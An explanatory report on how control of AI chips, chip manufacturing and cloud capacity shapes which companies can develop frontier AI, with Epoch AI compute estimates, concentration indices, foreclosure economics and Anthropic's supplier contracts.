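# Control of chips and cloud capacity, and how it shapes who develops frontier AI

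## What compute is and how AI developers obtain it

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run artificial-intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models require. A small number of firms design the chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and most of the finished chips go to data centres owned by a few very large technology companies. Frontier developers are the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Some are divisions of those technology companies, and others are their customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, owns very little of the hardware it uses. Decisions about who gets chips and data-centre space therefore affect who can build advanced AI, and competition authorities and export-control officials now follow them closely.

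### What an AI chip does

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. When someone sends the model a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs were, works out how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch.

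Most of the multiplications inside one step do not depend on each other's results, so a machine can do them at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does this much better than an ordinary processor. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images. They are now by far the most widely used AI chips, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips that give up some of the GPU's flexibility for efficiency on AI work.

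Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that the industry uses as a standard for comparison, has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, which have few digits. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, for example, would take one H100 about 1,600 years and 20,000 H100s about 29 days. In practice it would take longer, because real training never keeps every chip at its rated peak.

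The chips used to train a large model cannot work independently. Usually, each group of chips processes its own share of a batch and computes changes to the parameters, and the groups must combine their changes before the next step can start. Large models also do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split a single model across many chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to each other. A slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. A developer therefore needs a cluster, which is thousands of chips joined by a very fast network, with the power and cooling to run them together. The same number of chips spread among a hundred small providers would have the same total rated speed but would be far less useful for a large training run.

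AI developers use the same stock of chips for training, experiments and inference. Experiments test ideas on smaller models before a developer commits to a large training run, and inference means running a finished model for customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, used press-reported figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and concluded that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went in roughly equal parts to inference and to research and training. Research and training took a larger share in 2024, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer with a popular product therefore has to keep choosing how to divide its chips between serving users and developing the next model.

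Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and OpenAI cannot switch those chips to research. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI excludes them from its total for OpenAI's compute. It estimates that they provide up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI controls directly.

### Units: GPU-hours, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Buyers of compute pay by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). By May 2026, prices had risen about 30% from a year earlier. The most plausible cause is buying by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

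GPU-hours are a poor unit for comparing companies that use different chips, so analysts use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match a fleet's peak speed. A chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation counts as about 2.5 H100e, and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. The measure is based on specification sheets and ignores differences in memory, networking and software, so two fleets with the same H100e total may do quite different amounts of useful work.

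A developer's compute can be estimated from its cloud spending and the hourly price of a chip. Epoch AI used this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. Press reports of Anthropic's cloud bills implied that it was then spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year. At an assumed average price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 209,000 H100e running around the clock. The 90% range is wide, from 145,000 to 298,000, but few outsiders can do better because most developers publish nothing about their compute.

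OpenAI is the exception. It reports the electrical power its data centres can draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put this at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as year-end totals. The 2025 figure is enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. The OECD cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At full load, OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025 would use that much in little more than a day.

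In *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the OECD cautions that megawatts do not measure computing directly, since cooling and other equipment also use electricity. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the figures covering only the computing equipment. The table below gives its estimates on that basis, with the last column calculated from the others by division.

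| End of year | Power disclosed by OpenAI | Epoch AI's median estimate | H100e per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 520 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 640 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 920 |

Over the two years, computing speed grew about 17-fold while power grew about 9.5-fold, because each new generation of chips does more per watt. The early rows are less certain, since 0.2 GW is a rounded number and the actual figure could be a quarter higher or lower. The 2025 estimate is more certain because Epoch AI separately calculated 1.64 million H100e from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, close to the 1.74 million it derived from power.

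Friar also writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", and both grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Three annual figures are too few to show which drove the other. More chips let OpenAI serve more customers, and more revenue paid for more chips, a cycle Friar also describes. Either way, a developer that cannot get enough compute to meet demand loses income that would have paid for more compute.

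### From a chip design to a rented cluster

Chips of one kind, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200, show how many companies stand between a design and a developer.

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Designing a leading chip takes thousands of engineers, several years and hundreds of millions of dollars. AMD is Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, mainly for their own data centres, so other developers have generally had to rent them from Google or Amazon. The two companies also buy large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) lists them as both competitors and customers.

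Manufacturing starts with the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of these dies, and its management claimed in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators rely on its technology. Samsung also makes wafers for Nvidia. Printing such fine circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Its rivals Nikon and Canon never turned the technology into working products.

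The die needs memory close by, because it sits idle when it computes faster than data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory stacks on a shared base using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. It also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. AI chip designers could in principle get more logic wafers by outbidding makers of phones and other electronics. For packaging and memory, they had almost no other buyers to outbid, so output could rise only as fast as suppliers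 built new capacity. *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, a more recent I-Connect007 article relaying the market-research firm TrendForce, describes capacity on TSMC's most advanced logic lines as tight too.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the packaged chips into servers, which go to data centres. One is the campus at Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Lancium owns the land, and the data-centre builder Crusoe is developing the campus with Oracle. Oracle's cloud division runs the machines, which OpenAI uses. An internal Oracle fact sheet (2025) describes the campus as already running in September 2025. The trade outlet Data Center Dynamics reported in *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* that the plan was for 64,000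 GB200s by 2026; Nvidia declined to comment and Oracle did not respond. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, these would come to about 160,000 H100e and draw some 130 megawatts.

Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters use six weeks to six months after it is sold. With the 16 weeks in the factory added, a developer's capacity today depends on orders placed at least five months ago and perhaps ten, so one that runs short cannot quickly buy more. Buildings and power supply take far longer to arrange, and Friar writes of commitments "made years in advance".

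### The four ways to get compute

*Owning data centres.* xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, built the two Colossus facilities in Memphis, Tennessee, which held around 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. An owner decides how its chips are used and doesn't depend on a cloud provider, though it still has to get chips from Nvidia and secure electricity. It can also rent capacity to other developers. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

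AI developers can rent chips from hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners. In the United States these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and all but Meta rent out chips on a large scale. In 2025 Anthropic rented most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which also sell their own AI models. Its biggest site was an Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, which Epoch AI puts at about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 Nvidia H100s.

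AI developers can also rent from neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out. OpenAI has long rented from CoreWeave, the best known of them. In November 2026 it added TensorWave, which will supply 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity over six years (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is about a quarter of all the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

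Some AI developers get compute from a parent company that owns chips. Google allocates its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, a share of the largest fleet in the world, so DeepMind doesn't need to rent chips from another company. Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the use of about 1.6 million (range 1 million to 2.5 million). Much of the rest went to Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic, and to uses such as recommendation systems. A laboratory in this position has to persuade its parent company's management to give it chips that the company could rent out instead.

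Few developers rely on one method. Meta owns a huge fleet and has signed large rental deals, and xAI rented from Oracle before Colossus could meet its needs. OpenAI relied on a single provider three years before Friar wrote, and now spreads its contracts over many while "partnering rather than owning". In August 2026 it also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Leasing an entire campus is somewhere between renting GPU-hours and owning.

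Spreading contracts across several providers makes a developer less dependent on any one of them. It does less to reduce dependence on companies further up the supply chain. A hyperscaler, a neocloud and a developer with its own data centers may all be waiting for chips from the same designer, which may itself be waiting for a single factory to package them. Governments can also intervene at several points in the chain, such as by licensing chip exports or putting conditions on cloud contracts.

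## Who owns AI compute and who uses it

A company can own compute without using it, use compute it doesn't own, or have power over the compute market without doing either. OpenAI owned almost no chips at the end of 2025, yet it could probably use more than any other developer. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but it had no cloud business, so no rival depended on it for capacity. ASML does not rent out chips or train frontier models, but nobody can make a leading AI chip without its lithography machines.

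Market power is a seller's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers. It depends on whether customers can switch to another seller, so counting chips is not enough to determine who has it. Ownership and use are easier to measure, although the figures for both are estimates with wide margins of error.

### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up around three-quarters of Google's compute, while the other hyperscalers relied mostly on Nvidia. The next owners were far smaller, with CoreWeave at about 852,000 H100e, or 4% of the total, and xAI at under 3%.

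Companies rarely publish their chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from chip sellers' accounts. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and that share has been roughly half. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. These imply that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

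Those analyst estimates are mostly from 2024, so Epoch AI had to extend them to 2025. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI.

Hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller buyers, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the average price is 95% of the full price and theirs is 90%. Each dollar they spend then buys 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as the average dollar. Epoch AI runs the whole calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs and reports the median. Its estimate for Google's TPU fleet is just under 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

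Epoch AI's estimates use "owner" loosely. They assign each data centre to one company even where outside investors hold a stake, as in xAI's Colossus 2, and count rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds to resell to its own customers, so the hyperscalers control somewhat more capacity than they own. Another edition of Epoch AI's estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both editions show a rise, but they differ by four or five points, so the exact figure is uncertain.

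Epoch AI's published series runs only to the end of 2025 because Epoch had not finalised its figures for the first quarter of 2026. The distinction between owners and renters has since begun to weaken. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which designs them with Google. If Broadcom delivers the planned gigawatt in 2026, Anthropic will own roughly 600,000 of the chips, which could be 10% to 20% of that year's TPU production.

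### Use

The five frontier developers with the most compute are all American. The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of the compute each had running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls xAI SpaceXAI. The last column shows each median as a share of 16 million H100e, a middle estimate of the chips running worldwide at that time.

| Developer | Main owners of the hardware | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of world compute |
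| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank. DeepMind's range is wide because Google does not disclose how much compute the laboratory gets. Epoch AI starts from Google's 5 million chips and assumes that 69% were running, or 3.4 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, through business customers of Google's Gemini models, and 57% of the internal half. That averages to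 46%, or about 1.6 million chips. The guesses could be far off, because the plausible range for DeepMind's share of the cloud half alone is 20% to 61%.

The estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes mainly from its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if its Trainium and TPU chips cost less to rent than Nvidia's. About a tenth of Anthropic's total is chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. OpenAI's total excludes such chips, so counting both the same way would put OpenAI further ahead.

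The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. What share of the world's compute that is depends on how quickly buyers install the chips they buy. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, only the chips sold by the end of September were running, about 16 million. If it takes six months, the figure is about 12 million. Dividing 6.1 million by each gives:

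| Assumed delay between sale and use | Compute running worldwide | Share used by the five developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 million H100e | 31% |
| Three months | 16 million H100e | 38% |
| Six months | 12 million H100e | 51% |

The extremes are less plausible than the middle row because the delay also affects the 6.1 million figure. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta already assume that about a quarter to a third of their parent companies' chips were not yet running. With no delay, those two laboratories would have had more compute, raising the total for the five developers to about 7.1 million, or 36% of 20 million. With a six-month delay, they would have had less, lowering the total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. Epoch AI's inputs therefore put the five developers' share between a little over a third and a little under half if the same delay is applied to both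 figures.

CoreWeave's experience suggests a short delay between the delivery of chips and their use. In May 2025 the company reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by the end of the year it was deploying chips within weeks of getting access to a building. But chip makers often record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, and the trip from there to the data centre adds time.

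The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller language-model companies, firms running open-weight models, and systems that generate images, steer robots or recommend content. Recommendation is a large use, and Meta devotes roughly half of its AI compute to choosing which posts and advertisements to show. A developer that wants more compute can try to outbid these other users, who for now use a lot of capacity.

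The largest AI developers' share of world compute may grow. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Epoch AI gives an illustration, which it calls naïve, in which two developers that together have 20% of world compute keep growing at those relative rates. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Well before then, their growth would depend on how many new chips the industry could make.

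### How concentrated each layer is

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Take each seller's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of every firm's percentage share. A single seller scores 10,000, and ten equal sellers score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 8,100, and the remaining 10% adds only 100 if one rival holds it all, or 10 if ten rivals hold 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023, compared with 2,500 under their 2010 guidelines.

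The economist Piyush Akimitsu applied the index to the whole AI supply chain in a preprint with figures as of July 2026 (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The index rises steeply from the finished model back towards the factory. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
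| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu leaves the squared market shares of the smallest sellers out of the sum, so each score is a lower bound. He concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on model developers, the least concentrated layer.

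The model figure, which Akimitsu labels a proxy, is the weakest in the table. It comes from one day's usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. Its customers presumably want to switch between models, so their spending is probably spread more evenly than that of ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

The HHI alone neither proves nor rules out market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a firm may have a large market share because it is more efficient. Even a dominant seller can struggle to raise prices if new firms can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. The hyperscalers' discount on Nvidia servers suggests that some customers in this industry are powerful. Akimitsu accepts this but replies that his upper layers are single production steps that buyers cannot readily avoid. The reply is convincing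 for lithography, where ASML is the only seller. For cloud services, which have several large sellers and new entrants, the index is much weaker evidence of power over price.

The score also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu reports an 86% share of AI chips for a single firm, which would contribute 7,396 to an index. Epoch AI's count, which includes TPUs and Trainium chips, gives Nvidia a little over 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or about 65%, which would contribute 4,225. Both numbers are far above the 1,800 threshold. The market is harder to define for packaging, because CoWoS is TSMC's own process and a market defined around it gives TSMC a very high share almost automatically. The 90% share is informative only to the extent that chip designers cannot use another company's packaging. Akimitsu asserts that they have few alternatives but does not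 test this claim.

The choice of market boundary matters most in cloud computing. The index of 1,410 is based on revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary business software and storage. Fewer companies can supply the large cluster of AI chips that a frontier developer needs. If only three could, with illustrative shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the index for that narrower market would be 3,450.

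Using the broad cloud market, which gives a lower score, exaggerates Akimitsu's contrast between layers, because a cloud score that is too low makes the increase from cloud to packaging look larger. Akimitsu is wrong to answer that it understates the contrast.

The ownership data are better evidence because they count AI chips rather than general cloud revenue. In an index that sums the squares of owners' percentage shares, Google's 25% adds 625 and Meta's share of about 11.5% adds roughly 130. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold the remaining 34% or 35% of the hyperscalers' total. Their shares add about 400 if the split is even, and about 700 if Microsoft nearly matches Google. With CoreWeave and xAI included, the total is between about 1,200 and 1,500, which is close to Akimitsu's figure for cloud and still under 1,800.

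Shares of chip ownership differ from shares of the rental market because some chips are never for rent. But several companies have shown that they can build very large clusters, including Amazon in Indiana, Oracle in Texas and xAI in Tennessee. xAI went from building for itself to renting to Anthropic within months. About seven sellers of roughly equal size would normally give a buyer good alternatives, but an index of market shares does not measure whether a developer can switch after building its systems around one supplier.

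### The United States, China and everyone else

All five hyperscalers are American, so United States companies own at least 71% of world compute. CoreWeave and xAI bring that minimum to about 78%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the four largest American owners. Most of the remaining 17% belongs to neoclouds and other companies that Epoch AI does not break down, some of them American. Some belongs to national projects, which Nvidia groups as "sovereign AI", in countries such as France, Canada and Singapore.

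The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. The world total already includes those chips because Nvidia sold them, so counting them as China's would raise its share from about 5% to between 6.5% and 13%.

China's share also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an Oracle customer, and Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese customers from data centres outside China. Such renting was legal under American export controls in early 2026. A chip in one of these data centres has an American owner and a Chinese user, and may be in a third country such as Malaysia. Epoch AI does not track location, so its figures don't measure how much compute is in any government's territory.

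Estimates of the two leading countries' combined share are more settled. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, citing an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This fits the ownership data, in which identified American and Chinese owners alone hold about 83%.

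Chinese organisations released 79 (48%) of the 164 frontier models of 2025 in the Epoch AI database that Akimitsu uses, and American organisations released 68, although China has only about 5% of the chips. Smuggling and foreign rentals explain part of the gap. The counting method probably explains more, because it gives a small model the same weight as one that took a hundred times the compute. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, a chart from Epoch AI data updated in August 2026, shows that the United States and China still account for nearly all of the total when models are weighted by training compute.

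Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Anyone can download and run these models, so much of that activity may have taken place on American-owned chips. Their popularity gives Chinese developers influence over which models people build on, but no control over the hardware.

Further up the supply chain, Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, so the market's HHI, calculated by country rather than by firm, is 9,804. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024.

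Akimitsu shows why such a monopoly matters even though the metal costs so little. A 1% rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the finished product by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a chip (an illustrative figure), a tenfold increase in its price would make the chip less than 1% more expensive. A chipmaker could easily absorb that, but it could not make the chip if it had no gallium and no substitute.

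## How cloud providers gain power over developers who rent from them

A developer that rents its compute can usually survive a price increase by passing some of the cost on to customers, but it can't train a model if no one will rent it chips. Several of the cloud providers it might rent from also sell AI models that compete with its own. When chips are scarce, these providers have to turn some customers away, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a provider refused a rival because it had no chips left or because it wanted to hold the rival back.

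### High prices and other kinds of pressure

Chip rents rise when demand grows faster than supply. If the price goes high enough, some customers drop out and everyone still willing to pay gets chips. An AI developer then pays the same as a bank would for the same machines. Part of the price may reflect market power, and several powerful sellers in one supply chain can each add a markup. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of successive monopolies produces less and charges more than a single firm owning the whole chain. Higher rents hurt all customers, whether or not they compete with the cloud provider.

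A provider rations chips when it charges less than the price at which demand would match supply, and so has to choose who gets them. Long fixed-price contracts are a common cause. The sign of rationing is that a customer offers the going rate and still gets no chips.

Hold-up is a demand for better terms from a partner who has already invested and cannot easily leave. Suppose a developer has adapted its software to one provider's custom chips, and moving elsewhere would cost $200 million (an illustrative figure). At renewal, the provider can ask for almost $200 million more than a competitor would charge. Unlike a shortage, which raises rents for everyone, hold-up raises them for customers who are stuck, even while new customers get good offers.

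Foreclosure means using control over an input to deny it to rivals or give them worse terms. A cloud provider that does this gives up rental income to gain sales elsewhere, such as of its own AI models. Evidence of foreclosure would be a rival getting worse treatment than a non-competing customer that would pay the same.

A provider can also favour its own products by giving its applications and researchers the chips they want and renting out the rest. Rivals lose capacity just as they would under foreclosure, but the provider may not intend to harm them and may favour its own products because they earn more per chip.

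Under an exclusivity term, the developer usually promises to rent from only one provider, often in return for investment or cheap compute. This makes hold-up easier later, because the developer can no longer threaten to leave.

### When refusing a rival pays

*A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007), by the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, is the standard survey of foreclosure theory. They consider a firm that controls a bottleneck, an input that its customers need and cannot cheaply replace. An old objection to the theory is that such a firm has no reason to shut anyone out, because it can collect all the available profit through the input's price.

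Rey and Tirole argue that a firm that owns a bottleneck may be unable to collect the profit the bottleneck makes possible. Once it has sold to one customer, it can earn more by supplying that customer's competitor too. Competition between the two customers then lowers their prices and profits. The first customer expects this, so it won't pay much. If the owner signs an exclusive contract with one customer, or merges with it, that customer no longer has this worry and will pay more. In this account, foreclosure lets the owner collect the profit.

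Cloud providers face more competition than the firm in this model. Some also have a more direct motive, since customers who leave a rival's AI model may come to theirs. A simple condition describes the choice over a single GPU-hour that a rival wants to rent. Refusing pays when

d·r·k > q·m + s·p

The left side is the provider's gain from refusing to rent to a rival. For each GPU-hour the rival can't get, it loses sales worth r dollars. A share d of those sales moves to the provider, which keeps a fraction k of them as margin. The right side is the cost of refusing. With probability q, nobody else rents the chip and the provider loses its rental margin, m. If the provider owns a share s of the rival, it also bears that share of the rival's lost profit, p.

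If, for illustration, d = 20%, r = $8, k = 60%, m = $1.50 and p = $3, the gain from refusing is 0.20 × $8 × 0.60 = $0.96.

| Would another customer take the chip? | Provider's stake in the rival | Gain from refusing | Cost of refusing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, it would stand idle | None | $0.96 | $1.50 | Rent |
| Yes, at once | None | $0.96 | $0 | Refuse |
| Yes, at once | 20% | $0.96 | $0.60 | Refuse |
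| Yes, at once | 40% | $0.96 | $1.20 | Rent |

If the provider can re-let the chip immediately, renting is the better choice when its stake is above 32% (0.96 ÷ 3 = 0.32). If it has no stake, it should refuse whenever the chance of the chip standing idle is below 64%.

A chip shortage therefore removes the cost of refusing a rival, because another customer is waiting to pay the rent the provider would otherwise lose. The shortage probably also raises d. A rejected developer would normally rent from another provider and lose no sales, but if the other providers are also full, the developer's customers have to go somewhere else.

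The condition leaves some things out. The provider needs chips to serve the customers it wins, and during a shortage it could have rented those chips out. If the 60% margin ignores this lost rent, which is about $0.30 for a fifth of a GPU-hour, the gain falls to $0.66 and a stake of 22% is enough to make renting worthwhile.

A provider with power over a rival is likely to charge it extra more often than cut it off. In the example, the rival loses $3 of profit for each hour it is refused, while the provider gains only $0.96. Both would be better off than under a refusal if the provider rented out the chip with a surcharge of, say, $2. Refusal makes sense mainly when something prevents the surcharge, such as a fixed price list, or when the provider wants to slow the rival's next model as well as take some of its current customers. A surcharge is also harder to detect than a refusal, because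 during a shortage it looks much like an ordinary high price.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to describe its suppliers to investors before its shares began trading in November 2026. It published its prospectus, an S-1, on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as writing that its ability to stay at the frontier is "substantially dependent on our ability to secure compute". When its coding tool, Claude Code, became popular in 2025, the company did not have enough chips to meet demand. It limited free use and raised some prices. Anthropic also describes its environment as one "where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

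The shortage has raised the price of compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at prices significantly above those in its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the filing that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents for each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before. A buyer that needs a lot of capacity at short notice in a tight market would expect to pay any seller more, so the higher prices do not establish that anyone abused a strong position.

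*Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), a story from the news agency dpa-AFX, comes closer to alleging that cloud providers withhold capacity from rivals. It describes Anthropic as struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as they increasingly see it as a competitor. But the story is second-hand, and a shortage would cause the same difficulty even without rivalry. The Indian Express describes Amazon and Microsoft as having a backlog of demand for their computing power.

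Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that its compute suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026) and that conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute" (Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). A prospectus lists what might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits if it does. These warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers think the risk is worth disclosing, not that it has happened.

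The contracts show more about who could put pressure on whom. The amounts in the table come from The Indian Express. The end dates of the three cloud companies' contracts come from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, when some of the amounts were lower, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How it can end early |
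| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Mostly non-cancellable |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Mostly non-cancellable |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud companies are take-or-pay, so it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If its spending with Google falls short of the commitment, it has to pay the difference. These terms give the suppliers secure income and make it expensive for Anthropic to switch providers. The published terms are less clear about what the suppliers have to deliver. Anthropic's leases of equipment from Broadcom bind both sides unless one defaults, but Anthropic still warns that compute from third parties could be "curtailed,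 repriced, or terminated".

A long contract can also protect a developer from hold-up, because it sets the price in advance. Anthropic is most exposed where it has no long contract, namely on the SpaceX lease and any further capacity it needs.

#### The SpaceX lease

SpaceX's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude, yet in May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, for about $1.25 billion a month. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side and wrote that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's". Under those terms, either company could have left the deal by early November.

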